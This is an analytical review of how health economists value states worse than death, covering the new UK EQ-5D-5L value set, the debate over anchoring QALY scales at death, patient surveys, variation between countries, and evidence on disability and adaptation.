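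Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, then started again, interviewing 1,200 adults across the four nations of the UK, 92% of them by video call. Each person valued ten of 102 health states using the composite time trade-off. An independent team checked the data at five points in the study. After the valuations, participants could flag answers they would reconsider, and the researchers excluded those. Using a Tobit model, Rowen and colleagues estimated the value of the worst state at −0.567.

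Two surveys of the public, using the same questionnaire, placed the same worst state at −0.285 and −0.567. Both samples were large, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Opinions may have changed a little between the surveys, and one covered England while the other covered the whole UK. The quality of the interviews and the choice of model are more likely explanations, because critics had attacked both. The newer figure is based on better data, but a twofold difference between competent teams is a reason to treat any single value for a terrible state as rough.

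The old and new UK sets also differ more than the closeness of −0.594 and −0.567 suggests. Across all the states that each questionnaire describes, Biz and colleagues find an average value of 0.137 in the old set and 0.322 in the new one. (These are averages over possible states, many of them rare, and not over patients.) The two sets also rank some states differently, so a patient who moves from one state to another can be better off according to the old set and worse off according to the new one.

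NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* attributes the change partly to people now being less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, but notes that the questionnaire, interview method and statistical methods have also changed. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from OHE, a health economics research group in London, finds that anxiety or depression and usual activities now matter relatively more, and mobility and self-care relatively less. Pain is still the biggest concern. None of these sources can separate a change in people's preferences from a change in how researchers asked about them.

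### What NICE's decision changes

On 27 August 2026, NICE published an interim methods statement adopting the new UK value set for its medicine appraisals and guidelines (Lamb 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry). In its earlier consultation, NICE argued that preferences from the early 1990s were unlikely to match those of today's population, and that methods for collecting and modelling preferences had improved. It planned to use the new set only in evaluations that start after the updated manuals appear.

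The change matters because a value set determines how much a longer life is worth compared with a healthier one. Suppose the old set gives a patient's state a value of 0.3 and the new set gives it 0.5. A drug that adds a year of life in that state now produces 0.5 QALYs instead of 0.3. Another drug moves the patient to a milder state, valued at 0.8 in the old set and 0.85 in the new one. A year of that improvement now produces 0.35 QALYs instead of 0.5.

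Biz and colleagues found this pattern when they reran the models behind 39 NICE decisions. In all 17 decisions about cancer treatments, the estimated gain in QALYs rose, by 12.5% on average. In the 11 decisions about non-cancer treatments that improved life without extending it, the gain always fell, by 37.5% on average, and the cost of each QALY rose by 61.4%. The remaining 11 decisions were about non-cancer treatments that both improved and extended life, and their results were mixed. NICE accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, because treatments for them may look like worse value for money.

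OHE points to a tension between the new values, which favour survival, and surveys about how a health service should treat people near the end of life, in which many respondents put a better quality of life ahead of a longer one. The results don't contradict each other, because in surveys for a value set people answer about their own health. But a funder who wants to use the public's values for decisions about other people has to choose between the two sets of answers.

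### The case for dropping "dead"

All these sets put being dead at zero. In *Drop Dead*, Sampson and colleagues argue that interviewers should stop asking people to compare health with being dead, and that the comparison is unnecessary for health economics.

Sampson and colleagues start from measurement theory. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. On a ratio scale, such as weight, zero means none of the quantity being measured. Economists mostly care about differences, such as how many QALYs a new treatment adds, and Sampson and colleagues hold that an interval scale is enough for those. A rise from 2 QALYs to 6 is twice a rise from 2 to 4 wherever zero lies. Any two states could therefore fix the scale, so the standard gamble would work just as well with the worst state on the questionnaire in place of death.

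Next they argue that a health service doesn't need to know which states are worse than dead. If it aims to improve health, a given improvement counts the same whether the patient started above or below zero. They say the line would matter only if people below it should be allowed to die, which they consider a question for ethics, not economics. They also dislike a side effect of negative values. If a state can lie further below zero than full health lies above it, then raising one patient from that state to zero, a level as bad as being dead, counts for more than raising another from zero to full health.

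Sampson and colleagues argue that economists don't have to give death a value to account for medicine that postpones it. They say a dead person gets no QALYs because there are no years to count, whichever state researchers use as zero. In their view, being dead isn't a state of health. To illustrate this, they use the five-level questionnaire to describe a dead person, who can't walk, wash or do anything, but has no pain or anxiety. Living people can be in that state too, and value sets often give it a value above zero.

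The argument holds for treatments that leave length of life alone. It runs into trouble when treatments change it, because the number of QALYs in an extra year depends on where zero lies. Suppose researchers set the worst state in the new UK set at 0 instead of −0.567 and keep full health at 1. Each old value u becomes (u + 0.567) / 1.567. Now compare two treatments:

| Treatment | QALYs with dead at 0 | QALYs with the worst state at 0 |
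|---|---|---|
| Raises health from 0.2 to 0.6 for ten years | 4 | 2.6 |
| Adds four years in full health | 4 | 4 |

The treatments were equally good before the change, but now the second is much better, even though the patients and their preferences are the same. Alice's illness, previously valued at −0.1, would now score about 0.3, so ten more years of it would count as a gain of 3 QALYs instead of a loss of 1. Sampson and colleagues say that a different anchor would affect cost-effectiveness results. But this is more than a technical detail, because moving the zero changes how the length of a life is weighed against its quality. It would also change how a future of suffering compares with extinction, since that comparison depends on the distance to zero.

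Two years before *Drop Dead* appeared, Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2018), in *Setting Dead at Zero*, had defended the convention. As Sampson and colleagues describe it, their position is that QALYs need a ratio scale, and that dead should therefore be the zero. The defence builds on an idea called the zero condition, which *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y* sets out formally. In the simplest QALY model, the value of T years in a state Q is

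V(T, Q) = T × U(Q)

where U(Q) is the value of one year in the state. Zero years in agony and zero years in full health are the same thing, namely immediate death, so people should be indifferent between them. The model agrees, because zero times anything is zero. Being dead therefore has a value of 0.

Sampson and colleagues accept that being dead yields zero QALYs but deny that this implies anything about quality of life, since a dead person has none. That is a fair point about the dead, but it also means that a living person's state has a value of zero exactly when they don't care whether they get more time in it or die now. Which state that is depends on the person's preferences, and researchers can get it wrong. They could perhaps find it without using the word "dead" in an interview, but if they chose it freely, they couldn't rely on the result to show whether a longer life is better.

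So Roudijk and colleagues have the stronger argument about what the scale must mean. A critic might still doubt that values below zero correspond to anything real. *Measurement, modeling and QALYs* calls the zero of the main questionnaires arbitrary and questions whether values at or below it make any sense. Alan Williams, an economist who helped to develop the QALY, explained the scale by saying that some people are "more 'alive' than others". Sampson and colleagues object that this gives no meaning to a value of −0.5, since nobody can be less alive than dead. But the trade-offs give such a value a better meaning. If a year in a state is worth −0.5, two years in it cancel out one year in full health.

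A subtler problem arises when researchers average across people. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* accepts that being dead should be 0 for each person taken separately, but denies that this gives different people a common reference point. Suppose a certain pain would be equally bad for Rachel and Ross, but Rachel loves life, and the distance between being dead and full health is twice as great for her as for Ross. The scale sets that distance to 1 for both. The pain then lowers Rachel's value by 0.2 and Ross's by 0.4, so his suffering counts twice as much in an average. The paper proposes anchoring on people's largest health gains instead. That would still require an assumption about how those gains compare between people, and no choice Rachel makes about her own life can test it.

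### What people have in mind when they choose death

The practical half of *Drop Dead* is stronger than the theoretical half. Even if the zero has a clear meaning, a survey can measure it only if people answer the question the researchers think they are asking, and people often answer a different one.

Sampson and colleagues cite two studies, one of them from the Irish valuation survey, in which attitudes to euthanasia helped to explain differences in the values people gave to health states. A respondent who thinks it wrong to choose death may refuse to do so in an interview, however bad the state, which would produce a high value that reflects a moral rule. Some people with religious beliefs may prefer any life at all to death, and for them no number of healthy years would reveal how bad a state is. Someone who supports assisted dying may instead choose death to make a point about the right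 to it.

Many respondents also misread the task. In a study by van Nooten and others, more than 40% didn't realise that a trade-off over ten years implied a shorter life than they could otherwise expect. A healthy forty-year-old who accepts the premise is imagining death at fifty, and the loss of thirty or more later years may affect the answer. In interviews by Al Sayah and others, people were confused about what "worse than dead" meant. Such mistakes don't all bias answers in the same direction, and a larger sample won't necessarily cancel them out.

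An analysis by Gandhi and others suggests that values below zero carry little information. It covered composite time trade-off data from five surveys and, according to Sampson and colleagues' summary, found no meaningful differences in value between states worse than dead. Yet a person with extreme problems on all five dimensions is surely worse off than one with the same problems but no anxiety or depression. If the method can't distinguish these two states, it can show that people consider a state worse than dead but hardly how much worse, which is what matters when comparing a future of suffering with extinction.

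Analysts also clean the data by different rules. Engel and others reviewed 66 valuation studies and found that 36 of them left out answers because the researchers thought they rated health states inappropriately relative to being dead. Some exclusions are sensible, since a person who ranks full health below death has probably misunderstood the task. But a respondent who puts many states below zero may be pessimistic, and leaving such people out raises the average.

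Studies have found opposite effects when researchers remove death from the task. In 1983 Sutherland and others replaced it with descriptions of ill health, and values went up. In 1991 Erik Nord cited a pilot study in which removing death lowered the value of the best state, and he concluded that people rate every illness higher the more prominent death is in a task. The studies used different tasks, so both results may be right. Either way, including death in the comparison changes how people rate ordinary illness, though it should not.

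### What could replace it

Sampson and colleagues consider several other candidates for zero. Setting zero at the worst state on the questionnaire is easy, but it rules out negative values and so assumes without evidence that a longer life is always at least as good as a shorter one. Setting it at the worst state a person can imagine has the same effect, and each respondent will imagine something different.

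Labelling the zero "a state as bad as being dead" instead of "dead" keeps its meaning. Two small studies asked people to rate health on a numerical scale with this phrase at zero. The values resembled those from a standard rating task, and more of the answers were usable, because many people refuse to rate "dead". The phrase may help less in the time trade-off, where respondents still have to give up years of life.

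Unconsciousness is a more interesting candidate because, like being dead, it contains no experience. But it can last for an hour or a month, and a person can wake up from it. In the British survey of the 1990s, respondents on average ranked a state called "unconscious" above death, but some groups gave it a value below zero. If only experience mattered to people, they would value a long coma and being dead equally. Some respondents must have been thinking of something else, perhaps the hope of waking or the burden on a family.

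Buckingham and others compared short episodes of illness with sleep instead of death, so nobody has to weigh a week of nausea against the loss of forty years. But this comparison can't show that a person would be better off dead, and neither can Killingsworth's question about which parts of the day people would skip.

### When the answer depends on how long the state lasts

The QALY model assumes that the tenth year in a state is worth as much as the first. If so, a person who would give up two years out of ten to avoid an illness should give up four out of twenty. Researchers call this constant proportional trade-off, and Sampson and colleagues note that violations of it are well documented.

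The violations matter most near zero. Suppose someone could tolerate two years of severe pain, valuing each at 0.3, but would value each later year at −0.2. Two years would be worth 0.6, and ten years would be worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, or −0.1 a year. This person would rate the state as better than being dead in a survey about two years and worse than being dead in a survey about ten. Both answers are correct, but it would be a mistake to publish either as the value of the pain and then apply it to other durations.

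This person's maximum endurable time is two years. Peep Stalmeier found that people with such a limit can contradict themselves, in the standard gamble as well as the time trade-off. For example, a person might prefer five years in a health state to ten, which implies that the later years are bad. But when asked how many years in full health would be equally good, the same person might give a higher number for the ten years than for the five, which implies that the later years are good. One explanation is that people answer with a rough proportion, such as "about half", without working out what the extra years would be like.

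van Hoorn, Donders and colleagues (2014), in *The Better than Dead Method*, tried to build duration into the question. Their respondents compare being dead with a state that lasts for a stated time. Because the same task covers good states and bad ones, it needs no transformation of the kind that turned −39 into −0.975. It can also show whether a state that is better than dead for one year becomes worse than dead over ten. Respondents still have to think about being dead, however, so objections about euthanasia and religion apply here as much as anywhere.

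If values depend on duration, a claim that some illness is worse than dead is incomplete without a duration. Nearly all EQ-5D figures are for health states lasting ten years, and none of the value sets above includes a value for its worst state lasting a day or fifty years.

### Zero on a scale of life satisfaction

Wellbeing researchers often ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, and this scale has the same problem. To compare a longer life with a happier one, an analyst has to know the neutral score, at which more life is neither good nor bad for a person. The question doesn't mention death, so an analyst can't work out the neutral score from the answers.

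If n is the neutral score, a score of s converts to (s − n) / (10 − n), which puts the neutral point at 0 and complete satisfaction at 1. The table shows what this does to a person who scores 4:

| Neutral score | Value of one more year at 4 | Value of a year at 6 instead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

If the neutral point is 0, giving this person another year of life does twice as much good as raising their satisfaction by two points for a year. If it is 2, the two do equal good. If it is 5, the extra year does harm.

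One option is to set the zero at the middle of the scale, since a person at 5 is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. That makes 5 a plausible neutral point for an attitude, but a poor guide to whether a life is worth continuing. Someone may give their life a 4 because of a dull job and a failed marriage and still want very much to go on living.

Another way is to ask people at what level of satisfaction they would be indifferent between living on and dying. This is the right question for deciding whether a longer life benefits someone, but it is effectively a time trade-off. The answers will reflect people's views about euthanasia and the length of time they imagine, and most respondents will be guessing about a level of satisfaction far below their own.

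Some researchers leave open where being dead falls on the scale. *Happy with Your Capabilities?* uses data on subjective wellbeing to value the states of ICECAP, a questionnaire about what people are able to do and be in their lives. Its scale runs from the worst state on the questionnaire to the best, and the paper describes the relation to being dead as unclear and understudied in wellbeing research. Such a scale is sound for comparing two ways to improve people's lives, but not when one of them also changes how long people live. An analyst who treated the bottom of the scale as equal to being dead would be assuming that no life is worse than being dead.

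## Which health states people rate as worse than death

Many people, when asked, say that some lives are worse than being dead, and an analyst who assumes otherwise has to disregard their answers. Between July 2015 and March 2016, Emily Rubin, a doctor at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues asked 180 of its patients whether they considered some health states worse than death. All were 60 or older and seriously ill, with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease. In *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses*, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2016) explain that hospital trials commonly count deaths as their main outcome, even though a large minority of people in earlier studies, and sometimes a majority, had rated severe dementia as worse than death. As far as they knew, nobody had checked whether hospitalized patients agreed.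 Such patients might not, because people may choose more aggressive treatment as death approaches.

### What the hospital patients said

The patients rated each of ten states as worse than death, neither better nor worse, a little better, somewhat better or much better. The table shows the share who rated each state equal to or worse than death.

| State | Equal to or worse than death |
|---|---|
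| Bowel and bladder incontinence | about 70% |
| Relying on a breathing machine to live | about 70% |
| Unable to get out of bed | about 70% |
| Confused all the time | about 60% |
| Relying on a feeding tube to live | about 55% |
| Needing care all the time | more than 50% |
| Living in a nursing home | less than 50% |
| At home all day | less than 15% |
| In moderate pain all the time | less than 15% |
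| In a wheelchair | less than 15% |

The first six figures come from Daily Briefing's *What's worse than death?* (2016), the nursing home figure comes from Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*, and the last three come from *Worse than death?* (2016) by Albert, a palliative care doctor.

Fewer patients rated a state as strictly worse than death. According to The Penn Gazette, slightly more than half said this of incontinence, and a similar majority said it of the breathing machine. Live Science reports that fewer than 5% said it of the wheelchair. Press reports often merge the "equally bad" and "worse" answers. A Daily Briefing headline, for example, describes six conditions as worse than death, but the six qualify only if both answers are counted. The distinction matters because a state equal to death has a value of zero, so extra time in it never counts as a loss.

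Most of the states near the top of the list involve dependence or a loss of control, while constant moderate pain is near the bottom. Severe pain was not on the list, so we can infer very little from these answers about how people would rate agony, which is the main worry about futures full of suffering.

Rubin warns against reading the results literally. In a CHIBE post, *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, she writes that each description named a single problem and patients had to imagine the rest. Incontinence can be an isolated nuisance or part of a general collapse in health, and a patient who imagines the collapse will rate it as worse. People also tend to overweight whatever a question draws attention to, and to underestimate how far they would adapt. Most of the patients were not in the states they were rating. According to some reports, none had ever experienced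 them, but Rubin does not go that far. She told WHYY, in *What patients consider 'worse than death' can inform treatment choices*, that she did not believe people with incontinence alone would prefer to die, and that the answers reflected a fear of losing control.

*Health states worse than death* (2016) reports that Albert Wu, a health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought the five-point scale was too simple and the percentages misleadingly high, and that a time trade-off or standard gamble would have been better. Rubin replied that she had considered those methods, but that they take a long time and did not fit the larger study that included her questions. Wu is right that the scale is too simple to show degree. It has three grades for "better than death" and only one for "worse", so a patient who finds a state slightly worse than death gives the same answer as one who finds it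 unbearable. But a trade-off would not have solved the problem of vague descriptions. Someone who hears "incontinence" and imagines a final decline will give up years of life to avoid that decline, rather than incontinence alone.

More than half of the 180 patients rated life on a breathing machine as worse than death, yet none had any limit on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records. Rubin and colleagues suggest that such patients may expect to recover, may change their minds as death approaches, or may have doctors who never offer the alternative. A person can also put up with a dreadful state for the sake of their family. The study may also have missed some of the strongest objectors, since it included nobody who had formally refused a breathing machine. People who have been on the machine are divided too. *Quality of life and life satisfaction are severely impaired …*, a small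 study at one centre, found that a third of the patients would have preferred to die.

### Why a state seems worse than death

Catherine Auriemma, a critical care doctor at the same hospital, and her colleagues interviewed 29 older adults with serious illnesses, living at home or elsewhere in the community, about their reasons. According to the PAIR Center's *Catherine Auriemma Discusses Patient Perspectives on States-Worse-Than-Death for SAGE Podcast* (2022), they named a wide range of physical, cognitive and social impairments. These states most often had in common that they would burden loved ones or make it impossible to maintain human connections. Participants thought that which states are worse than death would differ for everyone, and that their own views could change with time and with their health. Auriemma's team concluded that asking patients which states are worse than death is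 a good way to find out what they care about but has limited use as a measure of how well treatment has worked.

Other interviews support both themes. For *How palliative care patients' feelings of being a burden to others …*, Gudat, Ohnsorge and colleagues (2019) analysed 248 interviews with 62 patients, their families and the professionals caring for them. Patients' sense of being a burden often came from concern for the people around them. In *What really matters to older adults in life and treatment*, older people facing severe disease said that feeling connected to life was pivotal.

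A rating below death can't be read directly as a measure of suffering, because it may also reflect other concerns. A man who would rather die than have his daughter give up her job to nurse him is partly weighing her interests, so his answer doesn't show how bad the illness would feel to him. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* cites studies from several cultures in which people, including physicians, rated a vegetative state as worse than death. If a patient in that state feels nothing, suffering can't be what makes it worse than death. Respondents may have been thinking of dignity, or of a family that spends years at the bedside. An estimate of the badness ratio k based on such ratings would therefore include these concerns as well as suffering.

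### How far people disagree

Even when people answer the same question, their answers vary greatly. For *A new method for valuing health*, interviewers visited 76 members of the public in the south of England and spent about 45 minutes helping each one think through their preferences. They then offered choices between dying now and living for ten years in a particular state of health.

Eighteen people never chose to die, even when the alternative was ten years with extreme problems on all five dimensions of the EQ-5D. Fourteen of them could not think of any health problem that they would rather die now than live with for ten years. The other four named conditions such as locked-in syndrome. Two people chose death every time. For one of them, the mildest state they rejected involved only extreme anxiety or depression. The other chose death over a life with moderate pain and moderate difficulty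 in washing, dressing and everyday activities.

The other 56 were spread widely between these positions. In the recorded choices, 18 of the 76, including the two who always chose death, preferred dying to the state halfway down a ranking of all 243. For these 18, about half or more of the states the questionnaire can describe were worse than being dead. The same number of people ranked death below every state. (The ranking was supposed to be each person's own, but one interviewer forgot to load it, so 17 people saw states from a standard ranking.)

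An average can hide extreme ratings. The researchers calculated a mean value of −0.667 for the worst state after excluding one person whose answers implied a value of −31. Including that person would have lowered the mean to about −1.2.

### Differences between countries and methods

National value sets are averages too, and they differ from one another almost as much. The table shows the share of EQ-5D states with a value below zero. The figures for Zimbabwe and Singapore come from Schneider, and those for the United States come from *EQ-5D-5L measurement properties are superior to EQ-5D-3L across the continuum of health*.

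| Value set | States below zero |
|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, three levels | 2% |
| United States, three levels | 4.1% |
| England, five levels | 5.1% |
| United States, five levels | 19.8% |
| UK, three levels | 34.6% |
| Singapore, three levels | 60% |

Between the three-level and five-level value sets, the share of health states rated worse than death rose almost fivefold in the United States and fell by more than four fifths in Britain. These shifts probably come from differences in how researchers ran the surveys and modelled the answers, rather than from large changes in attitudes to illness. The same differences in method could account for much of the variation between other countries, though religion, wealth or attitudes to dependence may explain some of the gap between Zimbabwe and Singapore.

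The 60% comes from a time trade-off survey. A Singapore study, *How is the most severe health state being valued by the general population?* (Gandhi, Thumboo and colleagues, 2014), instead used a "feeling thermometer", on which people place each state between 0 and 100. Of the 1,015 people in its analysis of the three-level EQ-5D, 74% considered the worst state worse than dead. Yet no other state among the 42 tested had an average rating below dead.

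The thermometer itself is probably part of the reason. Each person first said whether they would rather die now or live the rest of their life in the worst state, and whichever they liked less went at the bottom, at 0. Among people who preferred to die, the worst state scored 25 points lower than a state that differed only in having moderate instead of extreme pain. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that people were also reacting to the label "all-worst" on the card for the worst state. If so, some of those who put that state below death were responding to its name.

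### Telling people that they are dying

A change in the imagined circumstances can move the line without any change in the state of health. Kinchin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does context matter?*, surveyed 5,371 adults online. Each person made 20 choices among two states of the five-level EQ-5D and immediate death, picking the best and the worst of the three. For ten of the choices, they first read a short text that asked them to imagine a terminal illness, with three months or two years to live and with either adequate or limited support. The share of states below zero rose most for people who read about three months with limited support:

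| Country | No text | Three months to live, limited support |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| UK | 12.2% | 24.6% |

The text had no consistent effect on how much people minded pain, immobility or any other health problem. What changed was mainly how much they minded death. In the statistical model for Ireland, the penalty for being dead shrank from about 2.58 to 2.17. To put health problems on the usual scale, researchers divide the penalty for each problem by the penalty for being dead, so every problem now appeared 19% worse. A state with a value of 0.1 lies 0.9 below full health. Increase that 0.9 by 19% and it becomes 1.07, which takes the value of the state to −0.07. The state is now "worse than dead" although nobody's opinion of the symptoms has changed. (The Irish shift narrowly missed statistical significance, while those in Australia and the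 UK were significant.)

On the simple QALY model, the time left should not affect which states fall below zero. Kinchin and colleagues suggest that people may value life over death more when they have more time left. Respondents may also have imagined details that the questionnaire leaves out, such as fear or nights without a nurse. The results suggest the opposite of another claim in the paper, that people put more weight on preserving life when little time remains.

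### What a rating establishes

William Peace, a writer paralysed since the age of 18, had experienced six of the ten states in the Philadelphia survey. In *States Worse than Death*, Peace (2016) objects that the researchers asked people to imagine lives like his instead of asking people who live them. He also objects that "breathing machine" covers many kinds of support, so it is unclear what people were rating, and he takes any dread of nursing homes as a criticism of the homes. He most fears a kind doctor who silently assumes that his life is worse than death and decides that he has suffered enough.

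Nothing in the survey would justify that doctor. A patient who rates life in bed as worse than death is expressing a preference about their own future, as they imagine it that day. Schneider points out that the same patient might be appalled if a health service used the answer as a reason not to extend the lives of bedridden people. To find out what the public wants for other people, researchers would have to ask about other people, for example with the person trade-off, in which respondents choose between helping groups that differ in size and health.

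Negative values, which come from people rating imagined health states as worse than death, are also applied to real patients. Schneider cites a study of 2,073 patients waiting for hip replacements, of whom 18.9% reported a health state with a negative value. Most of them presumably expected the operation to help, so they may not have wanted ten more years in that state. But their decision to wait for surgery suggests that few of them would rather have been dead.

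A negative value for one patient's health state can also affect patients whose states have positive values. Schneider imagines that Bob and Claire have the same disease as Alice, but in milder states valued at 0.2 and 0.4. A treatment would give each patient ten more years in their current state, at an extra cost of £38,000 per patient. For Bob and Claire alone, the average gain is 3 QALYs, at about £12,700 per QALY, which is under the £20,000 limit that Schneider assumes. With Alice included at −0.1, the average gain falls to 1.67 QALYs and the cost per QALY rises to about £22,800, so the health service would refuse the treatment to all three. If Alice's state were valued at zero, each QALY would cost £19,000 and all three would get the treatment.

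Schneider concludes that economic evaluations should never count extra life as a loss, since a patient who finds life unbearable can refuse treatment. This is persuasive for patients who can refuse, but it leaves out young children and unconscious patients, whose cases Schneider sets aside, and would leave out anyone trapped in a future they had no power to end. Somebody else has to judge whether more life is good for people in these groups. For patients who cannot speak for themselves, Schneider's test is what they would have decided, and an average of other people's preferences about their own lives is poor evidence of that.

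## The disability paradox: how people in those states rate their own lives

Many people with serious disabilities say their lives are good, although outsiders expect those lives to be bad. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) studied this mismatch in *The disability paradox* through semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent.

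Albrecht and Devlieger used "paradox" to describe the puzzle of why so many people with serious disabilities report a good life when most observers think the same daily existence undesirable. Two groups can disagree about a life without contradiction, and Koch (2000) rejected the label in *The illusion of paradox*. Interviewees with a good quality of life and those with a poor one both linked it to a balance between body, mind and spirit, and to harmonious relationships. An observer who notices only the impairment would miss most of that. But nearly half of the interviewees did not report a good life, so the study gives no reason to think that serious disability makes no difference.

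*Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) reports a starker contrast. Among people with high-level quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs from an injury high in the spine), 86% rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of emergency staff expected life with the condition to be that good. However, "average" is a lower bar than "good", and Gill helped to compile the figures for Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide and so had a reason to pick striking ones.

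### Happiness in states valued below zero

If negative QALY values were right for the people who live in those states, nearly all of them should be very unhappy. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) checked this in *People in states worse than dead according to the EQ-5D UK value*. They sent a questionnaire to 10,000 people aged 65 and over in two Swedish municipalities, 2,000 in each of five age groups, and received 6,611 valid replies. Under the older UK value set, which puts about a third of all states below zero, 115 respondents (a little under 2%) were in states worse than dead. Their average age was 81, about five years above the rest, and two thirds were women.

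The questionnaire had asked about happiness and satisfaction in four ways:

| Question | Favourable answers | Unfavourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| How is your life nowadays? | about 45% happy or fairly happy | about 55% not so happy |
| In general, my life is… | 46% quite satisfactory or better | the rest |
| How pleased have you been with your personal life in the last four weeks? | 43% not dissatisfied | 57% a little or very dissatisfied |
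| How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10? | about a third fairly to very satisfied | most quite dissatisfied, under 15% very dissatisfied |

Nobody asked these 115 people whether they would rather be dead. It is hard to believe that the third or more who were satisfied would have said yes. We can infer much less about the others, because "not so happy", the lowest possible answer to the first question, covers both mild disappointment and despair, and many dissatisfied people want to go on living.

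On every measure, the people below zero were worse off than the people above it. Bernfort and colleagues therefore suggest that the value set may rank states in roughly the right order but score them all too low. They thought the later English value set, which has far fewer states below zero, fitted their results better. But NICE declined to use that set, and its 2026 replacement again puts the worst state well below zero, at −0.567.

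The mismatch may have other causes. The values came from British adults of all ages in the 1990s, and trouble walking may matter less to an 81-year-old Swede, whose friends have the same trouble, than to a 35-year-old Briton.

### Values from people's own health

An experience-based value comes from people who are living in the state. The Swedish agency that decides which medicines to subsidise prefers such values. *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states* (Burström, Sun and colleagues, 2013) estimated them from two large postal surveys of people aged 18 to 80. Respondents described their own health on the three-level EQ-5D, then marked a line from 0 to 10 years to show how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in their current health. About 45,000 people answered, and their average value was 0.91.

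Burström and colleagues used these answers to estimate how much each kind of problem lowers the value of a person's health. For the worst state, the sum is

0.969 − 0.125 (mobility) − 0.028 (self-care) − 0.136 (usual activities) − 0.090 (pain) − 0.208 (anxiety or depression) − 0.043 (at least one severe problem) ≈ 0.34

The older UK set values the same worst state at −0.594. Ten more years in that state add 3.4 QALYs under the Swedish experience-based values and subtract 5.9 under the British ones. But moving someone from that state to the best one for a year adds 0.63 QALYs under the Swedish values and 1.59 under the British ones. Adopting experience-based values to protect the lives of disabled people therefore also lowers the measured benefit of treating their conditions.

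No state in the Swedish set has a value below zero, which Schneider presents as a striking difference from value sets based on the public's preferences. But the line that people marked ended at zero, so nobody could give a negative answer. Suppose eight people in a terrible state value it at 0.6 and two would put it at −1 if they could. The true average is 0.28, but if those two mark zero, the survey records 0.48. A badness ratio can't be calculated from such data, because they don't show how far below zero anybody's life lies.

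The 0.34 for the worst state still deserves some weight because it is well above zero, but it is largely a projection, calculated from deductions estimated mostly from people with far fewer problems. Only 50 respondents had severe mobility problems, which on this questionnaire means being confined to bed, and 198 had severe problems with self-care. Respondents reported 148 of the 243 possible states, and only 80 of those were reported by five or more people. Severe self-care problems seemed to do less harm than moderate ones, so the researchers merged the two levels.

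Sun, Chuang and colleagues (2022) have since collected values from the Swedish public as well, in *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*. They interviewed 785 people using EuroQol's standard protocol, which does allow answers below zero.

### Locked-in syndrome

A person with locked-in syndrome is conscious but can speak and move their limbs only slightly or not at all, usually because of a brainstem stroke. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. In the English interviews, even the people most reluctant to choose death said this was one of the few fates they would rather die than endure.

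*A survey on self-assessed well-being* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) asked 168 members of a French patient association who have locked-in syndrome to rate their wellbeing from −5, the worst period they had ever known, to +5, the best period of their life before the syndrome. Of the 91 people who replied (54%), 26 left out answers that the analysis needed. Of the remaining 65, 47 (72%) gave a rating of 0 or higher, which the researchers counted as happy, and 18 (28%) gave a negative rating.

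The median rating was +3 in the happy group, much nearer to the best time of their lives than to the worst, and −4 in the unhappy group, close to the worst. An average over all 65 people would therefore describe almost none of them. The unhappy people had on average spent less time in the syndrome, were more often anxious, and were less likely to have recovered some speech. Religion, income and having a partner made no detectable difference.

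Zero on this scale is the midpoint between a person's best and worst periods, so a negative rating doesn't mean the person would rather be dead. Only 4 of the 59 people who answered (7%) wanted euthanasia, but 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Even in the happy group, only half wanted resuscitation, compared with 14% in the unhappy group.

Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that these refusals complicate the reports of happiness. A happy person might refuse resuscitation because they fear further brain damage, or because they are content to die if their heart stops. Still, someone who values each further year as highly as a rating of +3 suggests would usually want more years, so the refusals are a reason not to convert a happiness rating directly into a QALY value.

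### Why the two views differ

One explanation is adaptation, in which people feel bad at first and recover as they get used to their condition. Testing it requires following the same people from before they become disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, did this with a British survey that questions the same households every year. Life satisfaction ran from 1 to 7:

| Group | Mean life satisfaction |
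|---|---|
| Not disabled | 5.28 |
| Too disabled to work, but able to do everyday activities | 4.69 |
| Too disabled to work and unable to do at least one everyday activity | 4.05 |

The everyday activities were housework, climbing stairs, dressing and walking for ten minutes. Oswald and Powdthavee estimated that, as people spend longer disabled, about 50% of the fall in satisfaction wears off for the moderately disabled and 30% for the severely disabled. So if severe disability at first lowered someone's satisfaction by 1.5 points, a loss of about 1 point would remain. An analysis of German data gave similar results.

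The psychologist Richard Lucas used the same two data sets and concluded that people hardly adapt to disability. Oswald and Powdthavee think the statistical methods explain the disagreement, though they could not be certain. They compared each person with the same person in other years, whereas Lucas's method also drew on differences between people. Neither analysis found anything close to full recovery. An older belief that paraplegics are as happy as everyone else rests on a misreading of a famous 1978 paper by Philip Brickman and others. Oswald and Powdthavee point out that the paper's disabled participants were significantly less satisfied than its control group.

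Results for mood can be more favourable. Oswald and Powdthavee cite a study by Jason Riis and others, who asked dialysis patients how they felt at moments during ordinary life and found little evidence that the patients were less happy than healthy people. This doesn't have to conflict with the British data, because a patient can enjoy lunch as much as anyone and still think, when asked about life as a whole, that kidney failure has made it worse.

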